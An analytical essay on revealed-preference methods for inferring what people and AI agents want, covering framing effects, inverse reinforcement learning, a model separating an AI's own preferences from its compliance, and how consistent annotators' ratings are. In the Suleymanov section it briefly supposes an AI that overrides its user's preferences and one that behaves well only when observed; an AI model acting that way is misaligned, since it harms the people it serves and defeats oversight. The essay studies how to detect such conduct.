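Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious way of ranking options when choices depend on the frame. An economist may say that a person is better off with A than with B only if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the frame. If she sometimes picks A and sometimes B, the economist leaves the two unranked. The method requires no theory of why her choices vary, but it may leave many options unranked.

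Suppose our seller has a $2 card and offers it with limits of $4, $6 and $8. She asks for $3, $4 and $5. An economist who reads her offers as choices between the card and money finds that she always keeps the card rather than take less than $3, and always takes the money above $5. Between $3 and $5 her choices conflict, so the economist doesn't rank the card against those amounts. But the card's true value of $2 is outside that range. Because her choices are consistent below $3, the economist wrongly concludes that she would rather have the card than $2.50.

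Bernheim and Rangel let economists discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. That would solve the problem here, but the offers won't show that she misunderstood, so the economist needs other evidence.

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) makes more use of people whose choices stay the same when the frame changes. It applies its methods to pension plans with automatic enrolment. Suppose a company randomly divides its new employees into two equal groups. It enrols the first group by default and lets them opt out, while the second group has to opt in. In the first group 90% end up in the plan, and in the second 40% do.

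If a default never drives anyone away from the option it favours, then 40% of employees would join the plan under either default, 10% would stay out under either, and the remaining 50% would follow whichever default the company sets. Among the half whose choice doesn't depend on the default, four in five choose the plan. Goldin and Reck take these people's choices to reveal what they want.

We can't infer what the other half want from their choices, so the share of all employees who want the plan could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Narrowing this range requires knowing whether people who follow defaults want different things from people who don't. They may, for instance, have less money to save, or they may just dislike forms. Goldin and Reck develop tools for studying how people's preferences are related to whether they follow defaults.

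A person can also be consistently wrong. An employee who falsely believes that she will lose her savings if she changes jobs will stay out of the plan under both defaults, and researchers will then treat her choice as her preference. Similarly, the seller with the first-price misconception asks for $4 whether the instructions say "sell" or "exchange", and only a change in the price limit would reveal her mistake. The method therefore works best when researchers already have some idea which mistakes people make, so that they can choose frames that affect those mistakes.

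### Letting people reconsider

Another option is to ask people which of their own choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this using *axioms*, rules that consistent choices should satisfy. For example, anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants first said which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on their answers. They then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider.

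Many people wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them. The experimenters also included control axioms to help show whether participants would endorse any rule they were shown. According to the online appendix, 60% of participants selected all six real axioms, and 64.5% selected none of the control axioms. So most people were selective, though more than a third endorsed at least one control axiom.

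In a working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes. The abstract of the published article omits that conclusion and reports only that many people want to follow the axioms and revise their choices. This more careful wording is easier to defend, because someone who changes her choice after seeing that it breaks her own rule may have noticed a mistake, or she may not want to look inconsistent to the experimenter.

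Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also recorded people's preferences over both axioms and gambles and then let them revise either. A 2026 version of their paper notes that experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching", which is close to Kahneman's complaint about training people to value mugs. It also raises the possibility that people who keep their original choices do so because they consider them reasonable, in which case the axiom would be the wrong standard for them.

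Reconsidering does little for our seller. As long as the price limit stays fixed, her misconception raises every price but leaves her goods in the right order, so she has no contradiction to reconsider. If the limit changes, the experimenter can show her that she asked for both $3 and $4 for the same card. But she can defend both prices, because in the game she believes she is playing, a higher limit is a good reason to ask for more. She won't see the mistake until someone explains the rules to her, and then the correction comes from the explanation rather than from reconsidering.

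### Cards of known value

A researcher who wants to know what a mug is worth to its seller could first have the seller sell a card of known value. If the seller asks $4 for a $2 card when the limit is $6, the researcher knows the seller has made a mistake and has some idea what kind.

One card isn't enough to recover the mug's value, though, because an offer of $4 for a $2 card fits both the first-price misconception and a habit of asking for twice what something is worth. If she now asks for $5 for the mug, the misconception implies that the mug is worth $4 to her, and the habit implies $2.50. A second card worth $3 would distinguish the two, because she would ask for $4.50 under the misconception and $6 under the habit. With enough cards, the researcher could plot how her offers depend on value and read the mug's value off the curve without identifying the mistake.

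Of these methods, only this one works better when a person is consistently mistaken, because she has to repeat a mistake before anyone can learn it. It assumes that she treats mugs as she treats cards. The Zurich experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because people who had valued the card correctly still showed a gap over the chocolates. If that gap came from uncertainty about what the chocolates were worth, people made a new kind of error that a card of known value could not have revealed.

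The researcher can also ask about beliefs directly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this with language models. It asks a model what it takes to be true, estimates from the model's choices what it appears to value, and then works out how much of the model's poor performance comes from false beliefs and how much from values that differ from the intended ones. The paper notes that this describes only the model's observable behaviour, not the mechanism inside.

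The same division would help with people. An experimenter could ask each seller what she will receive if she asks for $4 and the hidden price turns out to be $6. The correction formula applies to sellers who answer "$4" but not to those who answer "$6", so the experimenter would know whose offers to correct. However, the experimenter has to think of the right question, and sellers who take their price from the range they are shown may have no belief about the rules to report.

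### Letting a machine learn the mistakes

A programmer could have a machine learn which mistakes people make instead of specifying them in advance. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether this was feasible in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers people's goals from their actions. Most programs of this kind assumed that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones.

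The experiment used simulated demonstrators, so the researchers knew what each was trying to achieve. Each demonstrator moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square, or gave in to small rewards on the way to a large one. Each kind had a second version that also made random errors.

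The program used a neural network to imitate how the demonstrators planned, then inferred the rewards from their behaviour. One version first trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. Another had no known rewards, but started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the demonstrations. This starting point assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Shah and colleagues scored each version by how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

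| How the program modelled the demonstrators | Share of the possible reward, on average |
|---|---|
| They always choose the best action | 67.0% |
| They choose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither form of help | 2.6% |

The version in the last row, which had neither known rewards nor an assumption of competence, learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. On new grids with the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 60–64% for the other versions in the table. A developer who chose the version that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked one whose inferred goals were of little use.

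Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed by the versions that worked. A neural network plans only approximately, which lowered the scores. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning, the score for the perfect planner rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning a planner's biases.

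Their detailed results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact calculation beat the learned models for every demonstrator that had a bias but made no random errors. With random errors added, its score fell to about 9% for two of the demonstrators, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve, well below both learned versions. Since people make random errors as well as systematic ones, the noisy demonstrators are probably the better guide to how these methods would work on people. But all the demonstrators were simulated, and the program relied on each having the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people are likely to have different biases in different tasks.

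A person's bias can even help an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she wants more. Our seller's offer is also wrong, but it rises with her value, so an observer who knows the rule can recover that value exactly. If she picked her offers at random, the observer couldn't learn her value from any number of them.

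### When an AI chooses on someone's behalf

People increasingly let AI systems choose for them, for instance when they shop or book travel, but an AI system's preferences may differ from the person's. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks whether an observer can separate the two sets of preferences from choices alone.

His model distinguishes *alignment*, which is how closely the AI's own preferences match the person's, from *compliance*, which is how often the AI follows the person's preferences instead of its own. In the model, each option has a positive value, *u* for the person and *v* for the AI, and each of them picks an option with a probability proportional to its value. This is the Luce rule, and with only two options it is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models. The AI follows the person with probability *α* and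 itself the rest of the time, so the chance that it picks option *x* from a menu is

*α* × *u*(*x*)/(sum of *u* over the menu) + (1 − *α*) × *v*(*x*)/(sum of *v* over the menu)

A chooser who follows a single Luce rule picks any two options in the same ratio whatever else is on the menu. With a mixture of two different rules, that ratio generally changes with the menu, and Suleymanov uses these changes to work out what went into the mixture. One of his examples, retold here with three hotels, shows how.

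| Hotels on offer | The person picks A, B, C | The AI picks A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50%, 33%, 17% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| A and B only | 60%, 40% | 47%, 53% |

With all three hotels on offer, the AI seems to have no preference. But when hotel C drops out, it picks B more often than A, although it had picked them equally often before. To find *α*, we first measure how unstable the AI's choices between A and B are. We multiply its chance of picking A from the full menu by its chance of picking B from the short one, and subtract the product with A and B exchanged:

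(1/3 × 8/15) − (1/3 × 7/15) = 1/45

We then do the same with the AI's choices on one menu and the person's on the other, repeat this with the menus swapped, and add the two results to get 2/45. Suleymanov proves that *α* is the first number divided by this sum, so here *α* is one half.

If we subtract the person's share from the AI's choices, we find that the AI, left to itself, would pick A, B and C 17%, 33% and 50% of the time, the reverse of the person's ranking. It looked indifferent because half of its choices followed her ranking and the other half followed its own, opposite ranking.

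The method can't help if the AI's choices match the person's exactly, because the AI may share her preferences, or it may have quite different ones and comply perfectly. Suleymanov points out that an AI that shares her preferences does her little harm when it stops complying, but if its preferences are the opposite of hers, even a small drop in compliance could do her significant harm.

Often an observer sees only what the AI chose. Suleymanov shows that if there are at least four options, the observer can still recover both the AI's preferences and the person's, apart from rare coincidences in the numbers, but can't tell which are whose. An AI that follows the person's preferences three-quarters of the time produces the same choices as one that follows them a quarter of the time, if the two sets of preferences are swapped. The observer can measure how far the AI and the person disagree,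 but needs a further assumption, such as that the AI complies more often than not, to tell which preferences are the AI's. Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in ordinary use, which might reveal an AI that behaves well only when someone is watching.

These are mathematical results, and Suleymanov illustrates them with constructed numbers rather than the choices of a real AI system. They don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the Luce rule is an assumption about how both parties turn preferences into choices. If the AI's choices between A and B shift for some other reason, such as the order of the list, an observer using the model could mistake the shift for a hidden preference.

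The model also assumes that the person's own choices show what she wants. Suppose she actually prefers C to B and B to A, but misreads the hotel website the same way every time, so her choices still favour A. An observer applying Suleymanov's formula would report that the AI defies her half the time. But an AI that noticed her misreading and corrected for it in half of its bookings could produce the same choices.

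## How consistent are the human judgments used to train language models?

Developers can seldom check whether an annotator's judgments are consistent, because each person usually judges each item only once. If an annotator scores a reply 80, nobody knows whether she would have scored it 80 an hour later.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave only weakly related answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and such answers are called *non-attitudes*. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the feedback used to train language models often contains non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before working out how to combine people's preferences.

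Someone who changes their answer to a repeated question may still have an opinion. Suppose a fifth of people change their answer when asked the same yes-or-no question twice. Two-fifths of people might be guessing, and so changing their answer half the time, while the rest never change. Or everyone might have a mild opinion and give the answer that fits it about 89% of the time. Distinguishing these explanations takes more than two answers per person. Ten could be enough, because a guesser would split their answers roughly evenly and a person with a mild opinion would mostly give the same one.

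### Two sets of ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two public datasets that other researchers had built for other purposes.

The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries held conversations with 21 language models. Participants typed an opening message and received replies from up to four models. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they never saw. The model with the highest rating then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each further message, and participants rated both.

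The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests once, in random order. The requests were ones that someone might send to an AI assistant. People rated them from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible), assuming the assistant would answer accurately and helpfully. A language model had written 11 versions of a request for each topic, from innocent to plainly harmful. The researchers chose mostly from the middle of that range, where they expected people to disagree.

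To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs of items that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

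### Similar words, different requests

The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues read all seven and judged that three pairs were the same request in different words, while in the other four one request was more harmful than the other. In one of those four, for example, the first request is about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the second is about gaining the trust of teenagers.

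A careful annotator should rate the two requests in each of those four pairs differently. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, people rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs (44%). This overlap arises because PluriHarms includes versions of the same topic that differ in harm by design, and a program that searches for similar wording will readily find them.

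The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent give better evidence.

| What both requests ask about | Average rating of each wording | People whose ratings differ by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
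| All three pairs | | 16.7% |

Across the three pairs, about 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, but one person rated the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Many people rated the two app requests far apart, but some rated one higher and some the other. The averages differ by only about a point, so the error is mostly random. The average ratings for the two reactor wordings differ by 15 points, which is a systematic error if both requests ask for the same thing.

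Whether two requests ask for the same thing is a matter of judgment. One of the app requests specifies that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, and the other asks for detailed steps. Yet when a request about self-injury added that the writer wanted to avoid the risks, Ghafouri and colleagues counted the addition as a real difference. A single researcher made these decisions, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an independent check would strengthen them.

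Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so there is also no baseline for telling how many of the 30-point differences come from the wording and how many would have appeared anyway. The typical participant finished in 65 minutes, which allows at most 26 seconds per request, even before we subtract the time spent on the 60 survey questions that came first. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the participants had passed attention checks, but there were only three checks among 150 requests, and a person can pass all three and still hurry through some of the other requests.

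They also ran a small survey with two reworded pairs and 15 participants. One pair showed a statistically significant shift and the other did not. Two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. A survey this small can show that some people respond to wording, as the classic framing experiments already had, but it can't estimate how many annotators do.

### Rated twice, or rated side by side?

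Some people in PRISM rated the same reply more than once, so the dataset could help supply the missing baseline. However, only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involve the same message and the same reply. In nearly all the others, a person gave different scores to different replies to the same message, which may reflect a preference for one reply rather than inconsistency.

The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. At the same 0.9 threshold, the main text gives 683 similar pairs, 19.9% of them inconsistent, while an appendix gives 43,933, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper also says that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, which fits the appendix better. The larger count may include pairs of different replies to the same message. Four replies make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 opening messages alone could supply up to about 48,000. If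 that is where the pairs come from, the 54.9% mostly measures how often people preferred one reply to another.

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 65 pairs to 44 whose replies also came from the same model, which they treat as ratings given on separate occasions. Their examples cast doubt on this. One participant thanked the model for its advice and gave its reply, "You're welcome", ratings of 100 and 50. Another, in the middle of a discussion about slavery, asked the model whether it wanted to change the topic, and gave its answer ratings of 90 and 59. It's unlikely that either participant typed the same sentence in two conversations and received an identical reply.

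PRISM's design suggests a simpler explanation. After the opening turn, one model produced two replies to each message, and these could be identical when the message was short or formulaic. The participant would then have seen the same text twice on one screen, each copy with its own slider. She might have assumed she was supposed to tell the replies apart, or moved one slider and ignored the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, as we might expect if some people left a slider in the middle. This is only an inference, but anyone with the data could test it, because Kirk and colleagues recorded which replies appeared together.

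If it is right, many of the 44 cases don't show whether judgments stay the same over time. Even the real repetitions were probably close together, because the whole task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories.

| Category | What the annotator is doing | Example, with the scores from one person | Cases |
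|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering because the task requires it, without any preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | Forming a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstanding the task or not reading | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
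| Genuine but unsettled preference | Expressing a real view that isn't yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

The categories are useful because each calls for a different response. A developer should discard a non-attitude, ask a better question when people are constructing their preferences, repair the task when it produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer statistical model of noise would not handle all four cases, because it would treat an answer that contains no information like one that contains information about a particular wording.

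Checking whether annotators give the same answer twice doesn't show whether they understand the question the same way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be perfectly consistent while they answer different questions. A developer might mistake their disagreement for a difference in values and build a separate model for each of them, when a clearer instruction would have been enough.

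The percentages are much weaker evidence than the categories. The analysis included only cases whose scores were at least 15 points apart, so settled preferences could not appear. The results therefore don't show that 57% of annotations, or even of PRISM ratings, are non-attitudes. The paper says its analysis can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

The researchers also assigned the categories partly by subject. They classed a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference someone might have about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks in that category, and they treat this as evidence that the categories capture something real. But the result follows fairly directly from their rule. The same slip of the hand would count as a non-attitude if a participant was rating a greeting, and as a constructed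 preference if she was rating the reply about Kanye West.

### Are consistent annotators harsher?

The paper's most consequential claim is that removing the least consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. If it is correct, inconsistency biases verdicts in one direction as well as adding noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency by grouping the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculating the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general. Most people had ratios below 1.

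This measure doesn't compare repeated judgments of the same request. An annotator who gives every request about burglary a 60 counts as perfectly consistent. Another who gives 5 to a question about how locks work and 95 to a request for help with a break-in counts as inconsistent, although she noticed a difference that the first annotator missed.

The half of the annotators with lower ratios gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be permissive, but the scale's upper limit could produce the same pattern. Suppose two people rank five requests on one theme in the same order, and each person's ratings have a variance of 900 across the whole dataset.

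| Annotator | Ratings of the five requests | Variance within the theme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 16 | 0.02 |
| Lenient | 40, 55, 70, 85, 100 | 450 | 0.50 |

The harsh annotator looks far more consistent because her ratings have reached the top of the scale and can't go higher. Dividing by a person's overall variance corrects for someone who uses a narrow part of the scale throughout, but not for someone whose ratings bunch up only on the more serious themes. The bottom of the scale can make very lenient people look consistent too, so the ceiling effect would have to outweigh this floor effect to explain the correlation. That is plausible if many of the requests are serious, though nobody has shown it. Having people rate identical requests more than once would settle the matter, because those who were merely harsh would then have no advantage.

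The published 18.6% should also be read with care, because it seems to be the sum of two comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful when most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half differed on 11. Together that makes 28 of 150, or 18.7%. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

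Eleven per cent would still matter for a safety filter. But PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline requests, and a small shift in score is enough to move those across the threshold of 50. Panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would probably reverse some verdicts too. Without that comparison, we can't say how many of the 17 reversals are related to consistency.

### The same patients on different days

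*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a study from Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities, was designed to measure repeated judgments. The researchers asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including the years of life the patient would gain, how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes.

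Each session contained 60 comparisons, and people could take part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. In two of these, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four were harder, and in the hardest two each patient had four facts in their favour. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients between left and right so that people wouldn't recognise the comparisons. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

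On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 34% to 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because whichever side came up more often would count as the usual choice. So even on the comparisons people found hardest, their answers carried a good deal of information. Answers were most stable on lopsided comparisons, and people changed them more often when they took more facts into account.

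These figures may overstate how consistent people are in general. Fewer than a third of the 1,410 participants remained in the analysis, and people who return for a third session and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't.

Some changes in people's choices may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. In the largest stable group, 147 people increasingly relied on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a system should learn from their later choices, or they may have been tired and found a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. Another 153 people changed both their answers and the weight they gave to different facts. Their views may not have been fully formed, or they may have answered carelessly.

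A single inconsistency rate leaves out the order of a person's answers, which can help distinguish a change of mind from uncertainty. Suppose one person chooses patient A four times and then patient B six times, while another switches back and forth but ends up with the same totals. Both depart from their usual choice 40% of the time, but the first has changed her mind and kept to it, while the second looks unsure. Even a lasting change can come from a shortcut, so the choices alone don't show whether the first person learned something. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

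The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions over about a week. Doctors' judgments might be more stable, and anyone's views could change more over several years.

### Ratings, comparisons and the other answers on the screen

Most reward models learn from comparisons, but PRISM and PluriHarms collected ratings. Ratings and comparisons can disagree, as choices and prices did in the preference-reversal experiments. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported a similar result for language models. When people both rated and compared replies, the two formats implied different preferences about 60% of the time. Some of these disagreements may not be reversals, since people can give two replies the same rating and still prefer one when comparing them directly.

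Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for PRISM because ratings show how strongly a person prefers one reply and can be turned into a ranking, but not the other way round. They accept that the rating slider is harder to use and makes each person's answers noisier. Before the conversations, they also asked participants how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them. Their answers were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular replies, which may reflect a real gap between principle and practice or just the different setting.

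A reply's rating can also depend on the replies shown beside it. PRISM participants scored each opening reply beside up to three others. A participant might give the same ordinary greeting 80 beside worse replies and 55 beside better ones, because she is using the slider to spread out the replies in front of her. Ghafouri and colleagues would count that 25-point difference as an inconsistency. It would not affect a developer who trains only on which reply she preferred, as long as she still put the replies in the same order. It does harm when a developer compares scores across screens, for example by treating every reply above 70 as good.

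The position of the options may also influence people's answers. Keswani and colleagues swapped the patients' positions at random, so a habit of choosing the one on the left couldn't favour either patient overall. It would still make a person's answers to the same comparison vary, so some of the 6% to 20% may come from position rather than from changes in moral view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for order effects, but their tests on PRISM and PluriHarms covered only time and wording.

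Judgments are most consistent when one option is clearly better or an item is clearly at one end of the scale. PluriHarms participants gave an average rating of 92.0 to three plainly harmful requests that Li and colleagues added as a check, and 6.6 to three plainly harmless ones. Of those who rated the two questions about Goldman Sachs, 89% gave ratings within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect people to have stable preferences when one reply is obviously better, though neither of their datasets tests this with repeated comparisons. Judgments are least consistent for requests that fall between safe and dangerous and for choices where each option has something in its favour, which are also the cases where a developer most needs people's judgment.

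## Do people understand the feedback they give to AI systems, and do incentives improve it?

An annotator with a firm view of two replies can still mislead a developer if she misunderstands what her answer will do. Sellers of a $2 card only had to understand how their offer and a hidden price determined their payment, and most got it wrong. An annotator giving feedback to an AI system has more to understand. To answer as the developer intends, she needs to know which criterion to judge by, what the developer will do with her answer, and what kind of system will result. If her pay depends on her answers, she also needs to know how.

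Suppose a user who seems to be a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. One reply gives only the dose, and the other also advises seeing a doctor. An annotator who thinks she is choosing a reply for this user may pick the first. If she thinks she is training a system that will answer everybody, she may pick the second. Either choice would be honest, but a developer who sees only her choice can't tell whether she was judging what is best for this user or for everybody.

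People seem to adjust their answers based on how they think those answers will be used. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to have. A developer would be mistaken to treat these answers as ordinary judgments, even though the people giving them had not misunderstood anything. The paper also cites work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that annotators have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness, and often interpret them differently.

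Experiments have measured some of the possible misunderstandings, while others are only plausible.

| What the respondent has to know | How she might get it wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | She takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer means informative | Annotators' readings vary, but it is unclear how much of this is misunderstanding |
| The criterion | She judges how well an AI agent decided, while the software treats her answer as a verdict on what the agent earned | Measured in a simple computer game |
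| The use of her answer | She thinks a reviewer will mark her down for an unusual choice | Plausible |
| The use of her answer | She thinks she is choosing a reply for one user when she is training a system for everybody | Plausible |
| The resulting system | She misjudges which kind of feedback will make an AI agent choose as she would | Measured with lotteries |
| Her pay | She doesn't see which answers earn her the most | Measured for the BDM procedure and for paid beliefs, plausible for annotation |

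If an annotator judges decisions but the software processes her feedback as a judgment of earnings, the mistake is arguably the developer's, but it damages the training data just as much as an annotator's mistake would.

### Showing an AI agent what you want, or telling it

People who use AI agents can describe what they want in words or let the agent learn from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. The 267 participants, all US adults, chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Each participant also decided whether an agent acting for her should see her choices or her instructions.

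Finally, the participants made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would compare these choices with predictions from two AI agents per person. Both agents used the language model Claude Opus 4.5, but one saw the person's 13 earlier choices and the other saw her instructions.

Each participant received $5 plus the result of one lottery. To select it, the experimenters drew one of four sets of 13 decisions at random, and then one decision from that set. The sets came from the participant herself, the agent that saw her choices, the agent that saw her instructions, and whichever of the two agents she had picked. Better instructions could therefore earn her a lottery she preferred, but the incentive was weak. If they improved one of the agent's 13 decisions, that decision had a 1 in 52 chance of determining her bonus, or 1 in 26 if she had also picked that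 agent.

| What the agent knew about the person | Share of her new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two of her choices in easy problems | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

People's choices conveyed more than their instructions did, but only by 3 percentage points, or less than half a decision per person. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference mainly to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. The instructions that Claude wrote from the same choices did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information could have been put into words. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's, and used words like "expected" and "value" where people wrote "highest" and "chance".

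The comparison favours choices in one respect, because the researchers tested both agents on further lottery choices, and an agent that had learned a person's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them. This matters most for participants whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice, for instance by switching from the safer lottery to the riskier one when the chances of winning in both fell by the same factor. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who never broke the theory, but each additional departure from it lowered accuracy by about 4 points for the agent given instructions and by under 3 for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. If the departures are mistakes instead, a plain instruction to take the higher average payment might be closer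 to what a person wants than her choices are. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when instructions and choices conflict, the person's true preferences may be unclear.

Participants were poor judges of which agent would serve them better. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% had picked that agent, which is not reliably different from chance. Their mistakes came from false beliefs about the agents rather than carelessness, since 82% of all participants picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

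A developer therefore can't rely on users to pick the better way of communicating. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Two choices predicted as well as a person's instructions only when the problems were difficult. When the researchers gave an agent both choices and instructions and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. So the same feedback can lead the two models to behave differently, and a user would have to know this to predict its effect.

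### Judging the result or the decision

Participants in the lottery experiment knew what they were comparing, but someone asked which of two recordings of an AI system at work is better may not know whether to judge the result or the system's behavior. For example, a delivery driver who runs a red light and arrives early gets a better result than one who stops, but drives worse.

Algorithms that learn from such comparisons usually assume that people prefer the clip in which the system collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the actions fall short of the best available ones, which they call *regret*. Suppose a van loses a point for every square it drives and earns 50 points when it reaches its destination. In one clip it drives two squares towards the destination,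 and in another it drives two squares away. The van loses 2 points in both clips, so someone who only adds up points has no preference, but someone who judges by regret prefers the first clip because the van is heading the right way.

Knox and colleagues tested this with a game of that kind, in which the van could also collect coins and lost 50 points if it hit a sheep. They taught participants the value of each event, so they knew which values participants were supposed to apply. They excluded participants who did badly on questions about the game or who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it. The remaining 50 made 1,812 comparisons.

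Regret predicted participants' answers better than the points collected did. Even among pairs with the same difference in points, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. The researchers had removed people who didn't understand the game, so confusion about its rules is an unlikely explanation. But nothing in the game depended on chance, so the experiment can't show whether people would still prefer a good decision that turned out badly through bad luck.

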